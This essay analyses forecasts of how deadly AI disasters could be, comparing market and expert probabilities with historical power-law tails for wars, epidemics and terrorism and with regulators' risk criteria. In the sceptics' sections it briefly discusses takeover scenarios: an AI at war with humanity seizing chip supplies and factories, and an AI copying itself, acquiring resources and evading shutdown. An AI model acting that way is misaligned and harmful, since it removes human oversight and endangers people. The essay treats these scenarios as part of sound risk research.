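The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey allows a rough check. Its experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Going from 50 deaths to 800 million takes about 7.2 tenfold steps, so the average exponent is 0.15 with rapid progress and 0.25 with slow progress.

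This calculation is much cruder than the one for Manifold. The 62% includes events that could count because of dollar damage instead of deaths, which makes the curve look steeper than it is. If only half of the 62% came from events with 50 deaths, the exponents would fall to 0.11 and 0.21. The experts also gave the 62% without assuming either progress scenario. Experts who assumed rapid progress would presumably have given a higher figure, but even 100% would give exponents of 0.18 and 0.28. Finally, the figures are medians, and the expert in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on the other.

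None of this brings the exponent near 1. For that, the experts would have to put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at about 1 in 26 million.

In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a conference in Oxford to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimates for deaths caused by superintelligent AI were 10% for at least one million, 5% for at least one billion and 5% for extinction. The corresponding medians were 30%, 10% and 1% for nuclear wars, and 60%, 5% and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic. Between one million and one billion deaths, these medians give exponents of 0.10 for AI, 0.16 for nuclear war and 0.36 for natural pandemics.

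At one million deaths, the participants thought AI less dangerous than nuclear terrorism, which they put at 15%. For extinction, AI tied with molecular nanotechnology weapons for the highest median. The AI curve is flat from one billion deaths to extinction, which is as close to the two-humped shape as a survey with three thresholds can come. But the question covered only superintelligent AI, so it left out ordinary malfunctions, which would raise the forecasts for smaller disasters. The survey was also informal, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves advise treating the results with caution.

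A shallow slope is not peculiar to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the superforecasters' median chance that a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, which was 4%. Their chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year was 0.5%. That is a fall by a factor of eight over nearly six tenfold steps, and the exponent is again 0.15. (Only 37 superforecasters answered the first question, against 88 for the second.)

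In the nuclear case, one explosion could plausibly start an exchange of hundreds, and the smoke could then cause a nuclear winter. The forecasters disagreed strongly about the risk of such a winter. Some thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that a global war would.

But people may also be reluctant to write down very small numbers, whatever the danger. Forecasts of biological attacks suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the superforecasters expected two attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050 and about 0.19 with more than 100,000. These figures are the sums of their medians for attacks by states and by others. They give an exponent of 0.5, more than three times as high as for AI. The experts on biological risks expected 3.4 attacks with more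 than 1,000 deaths, and their median for attacks with more than 100,000 was zero.

### From catastrophe to extinction

The last tenfold step on the curve goes from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity to extinction. Forecasters in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, estimated the probability of both by three deadlines. The table shows the median probability of extinction divided by the median probability of a catastrophe, using the results in Hadshar's post and the two posts on nuclear and biological risks.

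| Danger | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 2% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | not asked | not asked | 1% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | not asked | not asked | 33% |
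| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | not asked | not asked | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | not asked | not asked | 1% |

For AI, the ratio is higher for later deadlines in both groups. If AI were equally dangerous every year, both probabilities would grow with time but their ratio would stay about the same, at least while both were small. The rising ratio suggests that the forecasters expected later catastrophes to be deadlier than earlier ones, presumably because AI systems would be more capable by then.

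Subtracting the forecasts for 2050 from those for 2100 gives the risk that each group assigned to the second half of the century. The superforecasters added 1.4 percentage points for a catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, a ratio of 25%. The experts added 7 and 1.9 points, a ratio of 27%. The two groups disagreed widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is after 2050, but they seem to have agreed on how often one would kill everybody.

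The change has a large effect on extinction's share of the expected deaths. For 2030, the superforecasters' figures give an exponent of 2 on this last step, and extinction accounts for only about 9% of the expected deaths from catastrophes, again counted at the lower edges. For 2100, the exponent is 0.75 and extinction accounts for 68%. Two people who accept the same forecasts could therefore set different priorities if one is worried about the next few years and the other about the whole century.

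LEAP's figures show the same trend for smaller disasters. Its experts' answers imply roughly a 16% chance of the smaller event by 2031. Comparing this with the chances they give a catastrophe by 2030 yields exponents of 0.17 for rapid progress and 0.32 for slow progress, both higher than the exponents for 2050.

The superforecasters' nuclear ratios also rise, though, by a factor of about nine, compared with 18 for AI. It is harder to see why nuclear wars late in the century should be so much less survivable than earlier ones. Larger arsenals could be one reason, but part of the increase may come from how people handle tiny probabilities. But the superforecasters' ratio for catastrophes not caused by humans fell from 15% in 2030 to 9% in 2100, so they did not raise their ratios for later dates across the board.

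The pattern for AI also doesn't hold among the superforecasters who were best at predicting other participants' answers. Their ratios were 10%, 0.4% and 5%. However, there were only 16 of them, and the 10% comes from dividing 0.0001% by 0.001%, so a tiny absolute change in either number would change the ratio a lot.

Forecasters disagreed most about this last step when the threat was pathogens. For engineered pathogens, the biorisk experts thought extinction was about a third as likely as a catastrophe, a higher ratio than the AI experts gave for AI. These figures come from a survey after the tournament, which only seven of the biorisk experts answered.

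A weakness of all these ratios is that they are ratios of medians, which can differ from the median ratio. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the chance of extinction at 0.9%, a second puts them at 2% and 0.01%, and a third at 10% and 0.1%. The medians are 2% and 0.1%, which gives a ratio of 5%. But the three people's own ratios are 90%, 0.5% and 1%, so the median ratio is 1% and nobody's ratio is close to 5%.

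The median of respondents' ratios can also match the ratio of the median forecasts. For AI's share of the total danger in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute computed each respondent's ratio and then took the median, which was two thirds. Dividing the median forecasts for rapid progress gives the same result. There is no published median of respondents' ratios for the step from catastrophe to extinction to compare with the table, so small differences between its rows deserve little weight.

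### How averaging can create a heavy tail

A group's average curve can have a shape that none of its members believes in. For example, everyone in a group might give a 78% chance of an AI disaster with at least 100 deaths. Half of them think the tail follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5, which gives a billion deaths a 0.02% chance. The other half think AI will kill either few people or nearly everyone, so their curve falls to 14% and stays there at the highest thresholds. The group's average chance of a billion deaths is then 7%.

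Those are the two end points of the Manifold series, and the average exponent between them is 0.15, even though half of the group believes the exponent is 0.5 and the other half's forecasts don't follow a power law. In the middle of the series, at ten million deaths, the example gives about 7% where Manifold had 18%, so matching the whole curve would take more than two camps.

At any death toll, the slope of a group's average curve is the average of its members' slopes, weighted by the probability each member gives to that toll. Steeper curves count for less as the toll grows, because their probabilities become negligible. At high enough tolls, the average follows the flattest individual curve, scaled down by that member's share of the group.

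The method of combining forecasts therefore matters most in the tail. In the example, taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Samotsvety does, would lower the probability of a billion deaths from 7% to 0.6% and raise the exponent from 0.15 to 0.30. The median would be unstable, at 0.02% if the first camp had one more member and 14% if the second did. A market price behaves somewhat like an average in which traders who stake more money count for more.

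Real groups are split this way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's forecast was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. The average is 10%, and it would still round to 10% if the sceptics had said one in a million. Taking the geometric mean of the two groups' odds instead gives a probability of 1.7%.

A Metaculus question on whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity offers direct evidence about the slope. The middle half of the answers ranged from 13%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.9, to 86%, which corresponds to about 0.07. The median of 45% corresponds to 0.35, but the answers vary too widely to show a shared belief in a moderately heavy tail.

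The averages in the Delphi study have the same ambiguity. Experts put substantial probability on the catastrophic level as well as the middle levels, which Saeri and colleagues think suggests uncertainty about how large the harm will be. The same averages could also come from two groups of experts who are each fairly sure of a different outcome. For dangerous capabilities, the average of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 26%, but this interval only shows how precisely the study measured the average. Individual experts may have been much further apart.

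Averaging the forecasts doesn't make the expected deaths wrong. If the two camps are equally likely to be right, a 7% chance of a billion deaths is the correct number to act on. Averaging does undermine any inference from the slope about how disasters grow. A straight line with a low exponent would normally suggest that small disasters sometimes keep growing, but a mixture of opinions can produce a similar line even if everyone in the group rejects that idea.

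### The lines drawn for dams and chemical plants

Regulators of dangerous installations use the same kind of graph to decide how much risk to accept. They commonly draw two lines across it, as TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains. Risks above the upper line are intolerable, risks below the lower line are broadly acceptable, and operators have to reduce those in between as far as reasonably practicable. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's guidelines (FERC, 2020) include such a graph for dams.

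Criteria vary widely between countries and industries, but the permitted frequency typically falls at least in proportion to deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be at least ten times rarer. This corresponds to an exponent of 1 or more on the severity curve. An exponent above 1 makes the limit on large accidents stricter than proportional, which favours designs that cannot kill many people at once.

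One of the criteria in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is an accident at a single site that could harm 50 or more people once in 5,000 years. The HSE estimated the risks around roughly 1,400 British sites with large quantities of hazardous substances, and about 50 exceeded this criterion.

The criterion is a single point. Extending it with an exponent of 1, and treating harm as death, gives a line to compare with the AI forecasts. On that line, one site would be allowed to cause 100 deaths once in 10,000 years and a billion deaths once in 100 billion years. The second figure is only an extrapolation, because no chemical plant could kill a billion people.

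Spread evenly over the years to 2040, Manifold's prices imply a disaster with at least 100 deaths about once in 10 years and one with at least a billion about once in 200. Because AI is used worldwide, it is fairer to compare it with all 1,400 sites together than with one plant. If every site were exactly at the limit, together they would cause an accident with 100 deaths about once in seven years. That is slightly more often than the forecast for AI, so at this size AI looks like an ordinary hazardous industry. But the sites would cause an accident with a billion deaths only once in about 70 million years, and the forecast for AI is some 350,000 times higher. The gap arises because the forecast for AI falls only about 20-fold between the two sizes, while the limit falls about ten-million-fold.

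The conclusion holds even for one of the lowest forecasts on record, so it does not depend on a few pessimistic traders. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, which is about 700 times the chance that the 1,400 sites together would be allowed at 800 million deaths.

The comparison is limited because the lines for dams rest on better evidence than any line for AI could at present. *F-N Curves for Public Safety Risks Associated with Dam Failures* (McCann and Lundqvist, 2022) notes that historical data served as a benchmark for the guidelines now in use. Dams have failed often enough for engineers to compare a tolerable curve with an observed one. For AI, the upper part of the curve is based entirely on opinion, and a regulator who wanted to set a limit there would have to take its slope from another kind of disaster.

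## The view that AI disasters will follow the pattern of wars and plagues

Wars, plagues and terrorist attacks have killed people on many scales, so forecasters can use their records to estimate how quickly disasters become less likely as the death toll rises. AI's own record is too short for this. In *The curve of AI death*, scrooge mcduck recommends some sort of power law as the starting assumption for AI, because a power law roughly describes new plagues, wars and financial crises. In all three, the worst events do disproportionately more harm than middling ones.

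scrooge mcduck knows the rival story, in which AI causes a few car crashes and thefts and then, some years later, kills everyone at once. The objection to it is about evidence. An all-or-nothing curve is so far from the usual one that only strong arguments could justify it, and scrooge mcduck thinks that thought experiments built on fuzzy terms are much too weak. The post does leave room for AI to differ. Its curve may be "spikier" than an ordinary power law because events could move much faster, and a power law doesn't have to mean small probabilities.

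In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt defends a similar starting point. Most competitive forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question to supply a base rate. Most stories about the future, however vivid, are too specific to be probable. Steinhardt compiled lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, or about two per century. Steinhardt estimates that events killing at least 10% come about once in five centuries. The frequency falls tenfold as the toll rises tenfold, which corresponds to a tail exponent of 1.

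### Why small disasters sometimes become large ones

The case for a power law is stronger if small and large disasters grow by the same process. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, looked for such a process in wars between 1946 and 2008. They compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's. In civil wars, tenfold and even hundredfold increases were about as common as decreases of the same size. Interstate wars, which were far fewer, showed no detectable difference. A model that multiplies deaths by random factors like these reproduces the sizes of civil wars and, with more intense fighting, those of interstate wars over 200 years. Without escalation, the model produces too few large wars.

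Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while interstate wars could keep escalating. Clauset and colleagues think this explains why so few civil wars reach the size of the largest interstate ones. A heavy tail therefore requires a process that multiplies deaths and doesn't slow much once the death toll is large.

Epidemics multiply too. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that their death tolls can follow a power law even though their growth rates have a thin tail. Suppose an outbreak starts with L deaths and the toll grows exponentially at a rate r for a time t, so that it reaches L × e^(rt). If the chance that r exceeds some value y is e^(−by), the chance that the toll exceeds x is

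P(toll > x) = (x/L)^(−b/t)

This is a power law with a tail exponent of b/t. The exponent halves if either the average growth rate or the time for which the outbreak grows unchecked doubles. In these terms, scrooge mcduck's remark about speed means that faster disasters could still follow a power law, but a flatter one.

### How researchers fit and test a power law

Clauset and Woodard wanted to know whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007, and removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people, before fitting any models. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people.

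Power laws rarely describe the smallest events, so the fit needs a cut-off below which it ignores the data. Clauset and Woodard chose the cut-off that made the widest gap between the fitted curve and the data as small as possible, which turned out to be 10 deaths. They then found the exponent that makes the observed tolls most likely. For a quantity that varies continuously, this tail exponent is

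a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)]

where m is the cut-off and x₁ to xₙ are the n tolls above it. Tolls far above the cut-off make the sum larger and the exponent smaller. Terrorist attacks have a tail exponent of about 1.4.

The formula returns a number even if the data don't follow a power law, so Clauset and Woodard tested the fit. They generated artificial data sets from the fitted curve and measured how well a power law fitted each one. It fitted about 40% of them worse than it fitted the real attacks, which gave them no reason to reject it. But they also couldn't reject a log-normal curve, in which the logarithms of the tolls follow a bell curve, or a stretched exponential, whose tail eventually falls faster than any power law.

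They therefore estimated the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 over the 40 years with all three curves, refitting each one to thousands of random resamples of the data. The log-normal gave 11%, the stretched exponential 19% and the power law 30%, or 35% when the cut-off could vary between resamples. Someone who knew only of attacks with up to about 500 deaths could therefore have learned that one more than five times larger was quite possible. This is probably the best evidence for extrapolating from small disasters to large ones. But it extrapolates by less than a factor of ten, and the three curves' estimates already differ by a factor of about three.

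### What the records of wars and epidemics contain

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) applied the same methods to 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Wars above a cut-off of 7,061 battle deaths follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.53. The fit implies a 43% chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War (16.6 million).

Only 51 wars lie above the cut-off. The standard error of a fitted exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events, or 0.07 here. Halving the standard error would require four times as many wars, which would take more than 500 years to occur at the historical rate.

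Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, went back to the first century and included civil wars, civilian deaths and mass killings by dictatorships. They found 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths and a tail exponent of 0.67. Ancient death tolls are often little more than guesses. Historians put the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million deaths, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the estimate on 100,000 random resamples of their data. The exponent reached 1 in fewer than 0.5% of them, so the heavy tail does not depend on a few inaccurate death tolls.

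For epidemics, *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* estimates an exponent of about 0.62, based on the 25 epidemics since 429 BC that killed more than about 200,000 people. This estimate is highly uncertain, with a two-standard-error range of about 0.4 to 1.7. At the upper end, epidemics would be less heavy-tailed than terrorism.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal to the same 72 epidemics and found that it explains them just as well. A power law fits the 21 epidemics with more than about 350,000 deaths, but the log-normal fits significantly better when smaller ones are included. The power-law exponent also rises from 0.344 when the cut-off is raised from 33,000 deaths to 350,000, as one would expect if the true curve were log-normal and kept getting steeper.

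The two curves are hard to tell apart in the data, but their estimates differ widely at a billion deaths. Corral's power law implies that 2.9% of epidemics that kill at least 33,000 people would kill at least a billion, while his log-normal implies 0.4%. Other curves give much lower numbers. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* builds on an analysis that fitted 111 types of distribution to deaths from war and terrorism, and reports astronomically low yearly chances of extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, described a war that kills a billion people as extremely unlikely, but "not astronomically unlikely".

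### From 100 deaths to one billion

The table applies measured exponents to AI. Each row starts from the 78% chance Manifold's traders gave to AI causing at least 100 deaths before 2040. With Clauset's exponent for interstate wars, each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by about 3.4. The seven increases from 100 deaths to a billion divide it by about 5,100, leaving a chance of about 0.015%.

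| Type of disaster | Source | Tail exponent | Chance of at least one billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | Clauset and Woodard | 1.4 | 1 in 8 billion |
| Floods | Hanson | 1.35 | 1 in 3.6 billion |
| Events that kill at least 1% of humanity | Steinhardt | 1 | 1 in 13 million |
| Wars and mass killings since the first century | Cirillo and Taleb | 0.67 | 1 in 63,000 |
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* | 0.62 | 1 in 28,000 |
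| Hurricanes | Hanson | 0.58 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Interstate wars | Clauset | 0.53 | 1 in 6,600 |
| Earthquakes, and an older estimate for wars | Hanson | 0.41 | 1 in 950 |
| Epidemics above 33,000 deaths | Corral | 0.344 | 1 in 330 |
| Whooping cough and measles | Hanson | 0.26 | 1 in 85 |
| AI, from the market's own prices | Manifold | 0.15 | 1 in 14 (7%) |

Hanson collected his exponents from earlier studies, and he notes that many researchers dispute how widely such power laws apply.

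The market's 7% is about 460 times the figure from interstate wars and about 2,000 times the figure from large epidemics. Even the flattest measured curve, for two childhood diseases, gives 1.2%. Anyone who accepts both the 78% and the historical exponents must therefore reject the 7%. This means scrooge mcduck's argument for a power law does not support the prices in scrooge mcduck's own markets.

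Moving Clauset's exponent for interstate wars by one standard error in either direction changes the result from 1 in 6,600 to about 1 in 2,100 or 1 in 20,000. The 78% corresponds to 1.5 expected disasters, and starting from that number would roughly double the chances in the table.

A more serious problem is that nobody measured these exponents at 100 deaths. The fit for interstate wars begins at 7,061 deaths and the one for large epidemics at 200,000. The market gives a 25% chance of at least one million deaths, which is above both cut-offs. Starting from there instead gives a 0.6% chance of a billion deaths with the war exponent and 0.3% with the epidemic one, which would make the market's probability of a billion deaths only 10 to 20 times too high. But this calculation assumes the 25% is right, and anyone who trusts the historical slopes would probably think it is too high as well.

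War statistics also allow a direct comparison, without any AI forecast. According to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, Clauset calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a range from under 400 years to 11,000. That is around a 1% chance before 2040, compared with 7% for AI. Clauset told Nautilus that nobody should use such numbers as predictions. He meant the calculation as a test of whether the rules that generate wars could have stayed the same throughout history, and he concluded that they could not have. (The world did not even have a billion people until about 1800.)

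### Which disasters resemble AI

The choice of comparison affects the forecast more than any detail of the fitting, because replacing the exponent for interstate wars with the one for terrorism lowers the estimated chance of a billion deaths by a factor of about a million.

The choice is difficult even within one type of disaster. According to Clauset and Woodard, the tail exponent is about 1.4 for all terrorist attacks but about 0.93 for those in which the terrorists and their targets come from different countries. A cross-border attack using AI could be placed in either class, and the two resulting forecasts for a billion deaths differ by a factor of about 2,000.

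Results also depend on what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) compares whole wars, which have tail exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7, with the individual clashes inside a war, which have exponents of about 1.5. The two sets of exponents are compatible, since adding up simulated clashes produces wars with the observed exponents. Manifold's rules combine all deaths from a single fault, so its disasters are more like wars than clashes. A database that logged each failure separately would probably show a steeper curve for the same deaths.

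The exponent also depends on how size is measured. Hanson reports an exponent of about 1 for the energy that earthquakes release but 0.41 for the deaths they cause. Deaths seem to rise faster than the strength of the shock, and he suggests that large disasters may do extra harm by making societies collapse. If that is right, even a good forecast of the technical severity of AI failures would not be enough to predict how many people they would kill.

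*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) considers comparisons such as asteroid impacts, the effects of intelligent species on other species, and biological attacks, whose death tolls it extrapolates with a power law to eight billion. It also gives reasons to doubt the comparison with intelligent species, such as that humans may differ in kind from a superhuman AI. AI could cause several types of disaster, so a mixture of reference classes is more sensible than any single one. If a tenth of AI disasters with at least 100 deaths behaved like large epidemics and the rest like terrorist attacks, the chance of such a disaster killing a billion people would be about 1 in 280,000, and almost all of that chance would come from the disasters that behaved like epidemics.

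AI's own record cannot yet show whether AI disasters will follow the pattern of wars and plagues. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal or nearly fatal incidents and sorted them into five groups: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. The findings, which Tuovinen calls tentative, are useful for seeing how AI has harmed people so far, but fitting the tail of the distribution would require data on dozens of large disasters.

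### The Lucretius problem

Carpenter and colleagues use Taleb's term, the Lucretius problem, for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. In its simplest form, it is the belief that nothing worse than the worst known event can happen. They object that the distribution of harm may change. The worst disasters may keep getting worse, or very bad ones may become more common as people and machines learn how to cause them.

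A fitted power law avoids the simplest form of the mistake because it gives some probability to death tolls larger than any seen so far, which is why Taleb uses such curves. But using the curve still means assuming that future disasters will come from the same process as past ones, which is the assumption a new technology is most likely to make false.

Interstate wars offer some evidence that the pattern may hold even when technology and society change. Weapons, communications, public health and the number of states changed enormously between 1823 and 2003, yet Clauset found no detectable change in how often wars occurred or how large they became, which he calls a profound mystery. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because large wars are so rare that a real change could easily go unnoticed. Clauset estimates that the relative calm since the Second World War would have to last about another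 century before it could be distinguished from chance.

Carpenter and colleagues propose adding imagined disasters to the observed ones. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability of each and its losses. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. One exercise described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and specified the street corner, wind speed and time of day. Insurers could estimate the damage even though no such attack had ever happened.

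This method seems better for estimating severity than for estimating probability. Steinhardt's warning about overly specific stories applies to probability estimates, and underwriters have no past cases to help them check whether a scenario is a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-10,000 event. But Carpenter and colleagues expect that spelling out implausible scenarios would make some look less likely, so the method could also reduce exaggerated fears.

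### Whether a weak comparison is better than none

Taleb argues that people who say "this one is different" need a real reason to ignore the general statistics. Steinhardt thinks AI offers such a reason because it shares properties with things that have killed 1% of humanity within a decade. It can copy itself and adapt like a pathogen, and may be able to coordinate and seek power like an army. Being new would not be reason enough, since no new technology has yet killed that many people that quickly. The historical rate gives about a 5% chance over 25 years of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and Steinhardt adds 10 percentage points for AI.

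So only a third of Steinhardt's total came from the reference class, and the rest came from judgement about AI. The historical record is still useful, because it shows that a 7% chance of a billion deaths requires a curve flatter than any in the table. Anyone defending that number has to explain why AI disasters would follow such a flat curve. In the model of growing outbreaks, for example, lowering the exponent from 0.62 to 0.15 would require AI disasters to grow about four times as fast as epidemics, or to go unchecked for four times as long.

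The record is much less useful for setting the final probability. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AI disasters will follow the exponent for interstate wars, and sees a 20% chance of a billion deaths before 2040 if they don't. The total probability of a billion deaths is then about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the comparison is wrong. Raising that 5% to 10% would roughly double the total, but doubling the estimate from the war record would barely change it.

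## The view that very large death tolls are far less likely than small ones

Many superforecasters and other sceptics expect AI to play a part in deadly accidents and attacks, but think the probability of such an event drops quickly as the death toll rises. They base this view more on what would have to go wrong before an AI disaster could kill millions of people than on the records of wars and plagues.

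### What would stop a disaster from growing

Hadshar collects the reasons that teams in the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, gave for their forecasts. According to one team, perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes that don't depend on the rest of civilisation. A third team argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no reason to hunt down every villager in Papua New Guinea, because they would pose no more threat to it than raccoons do.

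These arguments apply to the last step of the severity curve, from a catastrophe to extinction. They give little reason to lower estimates of the chance of a billion deaths, since a disaster could spare every remote village and still kill several billion people.

Other arguments also apply to smaller catastrophes. Before it could kill everyone, an AI would need control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories, and one team expected the major military powers to attack it while it was trying to gain that control. Another team doubted that intelligence alone could produce a pathogen able to kill a tenth of humanity. Somebody would have to run many laboratory experiments, then manufacture and release the pathogen, possibly without help from its intended victims. AI might also speed up the development of countermeasures, although antidotes and vaccines would still take time to produce.

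The more worried forecasters replied that an AI could kill people without looking for them. In one team's example, an AI lowers the oxygen level of the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. This would also kill people in remote villages, but it requires technology far beyond anything needed for a smaller disaster, so the example is weak evidence that extinction is likely.

Doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive lowered some forecasts in the XPT, but they explain much less in the 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned participants. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group's median was 88%.

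Some sceptics thought that such an AI would also need strong physical capabilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group instead took as its precedent the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group gave 40%. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would give about 2.7% by 2100, whereas the sceptics forecast a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe by then. The two figures cover different outcomes, so they aren't strictly comparable,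 but timing seems to explain part of the gap. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

In an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that people in the XPT who worried about one danger tended to worry about others. He suggests that the disagreement may be over how fragile the world is in general, for example over whether regulators usually respond well. But specific evidence about AI could also move the sceptics, who would raise their forecast from about 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. They gave that finding only about a 1% chance.

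### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest account of why institutions would limit the damage. Their original essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), compares AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that there are limits to how fast new methods can become products and how fast people and organisations can adopt them. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They reject scenarios of a sudden leap in capability and expect people and organisations to remain in control.

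Their essay describes what they consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities. Someone could accept that description and still hold almost any view about how likely the largest disasters are, because a forecast can combine a low median death toll with a real chance of a very large one. Manifold's traders, for example, gave a 7% chance to a billion deaths before 2040, though their prices implied a median toll of between 1,000 and 10,000 for the worst disaster.

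Slow adoption of AI gives some protection against accidents, because an AI can't accidentally crash a power grid it doesn't run, but much less against deliberate attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker can use a new capability without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Its argument about misuse instead depends on the balance between attack and defence. A biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that is hard to get from written instructions. Governments can intervene by screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps.

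Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a superhuman scale, but defenders used these tools too and often knew their own systems better. Even so, in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect AI to cause similar trouble for poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids. Frequent damage that rarely spreads far fits a steep severity curve. The precedent is weak evidence about deaths, though, because the attacks they describe mostly cost money.

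Kapoor and Narayanan call the remedy resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Resilience spreads defences across society, whereas restricting access to AI models relies on a single chokepoint and would gain a few months at most, because openly available models are close behind the best ones. But they call the government's efforts on resilience underwhelming, so some of the defences that would make very large death tolls far less likely than small ones do not exist yet. Narayanan is more optimistic about preparedness for catastrophes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same ideas: "We have work to do but we're on track."

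In the latest version of this position, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They argue that how quickly AI affects society will depend on how quickly people and organisations change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to track it for early warning of its effects, but they don't accept that it would lead to explosive progress. Most tests of AI's research ability use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended test, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.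 Better results would also matter for the severity curve, because defences that take years to build would have to keep up with faster progress in AI.

The AI Futures Project disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing against the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people could rely on controlling AI systems without aligning their goals.

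### How barriers multiply

Much of the case for a steep curve has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that every tenfold rise in deaths requires one more barrier to fail. A faulty system might kill 100 people before its operators shut it down, 1,000 if the shutdown also fails, and 10,000 if the emergency services then can't cope. The probability of reaching a toll n steps above 100 is

P(100 × 10ⁿ deaths or more) = P(100 deaths or more) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

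where each q is the chance that a barrier fails once all the earlier ones have failed. Seven barriers separate 100 deaths from one billion. The table starts from Manifold's 78% for at least 100 deaths and uses invented chances of failure.

| Chance that each barrier fails | 10,000 deaths or more | 1 million or more | 100 million or more | 1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 38% | 19% | 9% | 6% |
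| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 in 13 million |
| Falls from 70% for the first to 10% for the last, in equal steps | 33% | 7% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The market's 7% probability of a billion deaths implies that the typical barrier fails about 71% of the time. If the typical barrier failed only half the time, the probability would be less than a tenth as large.

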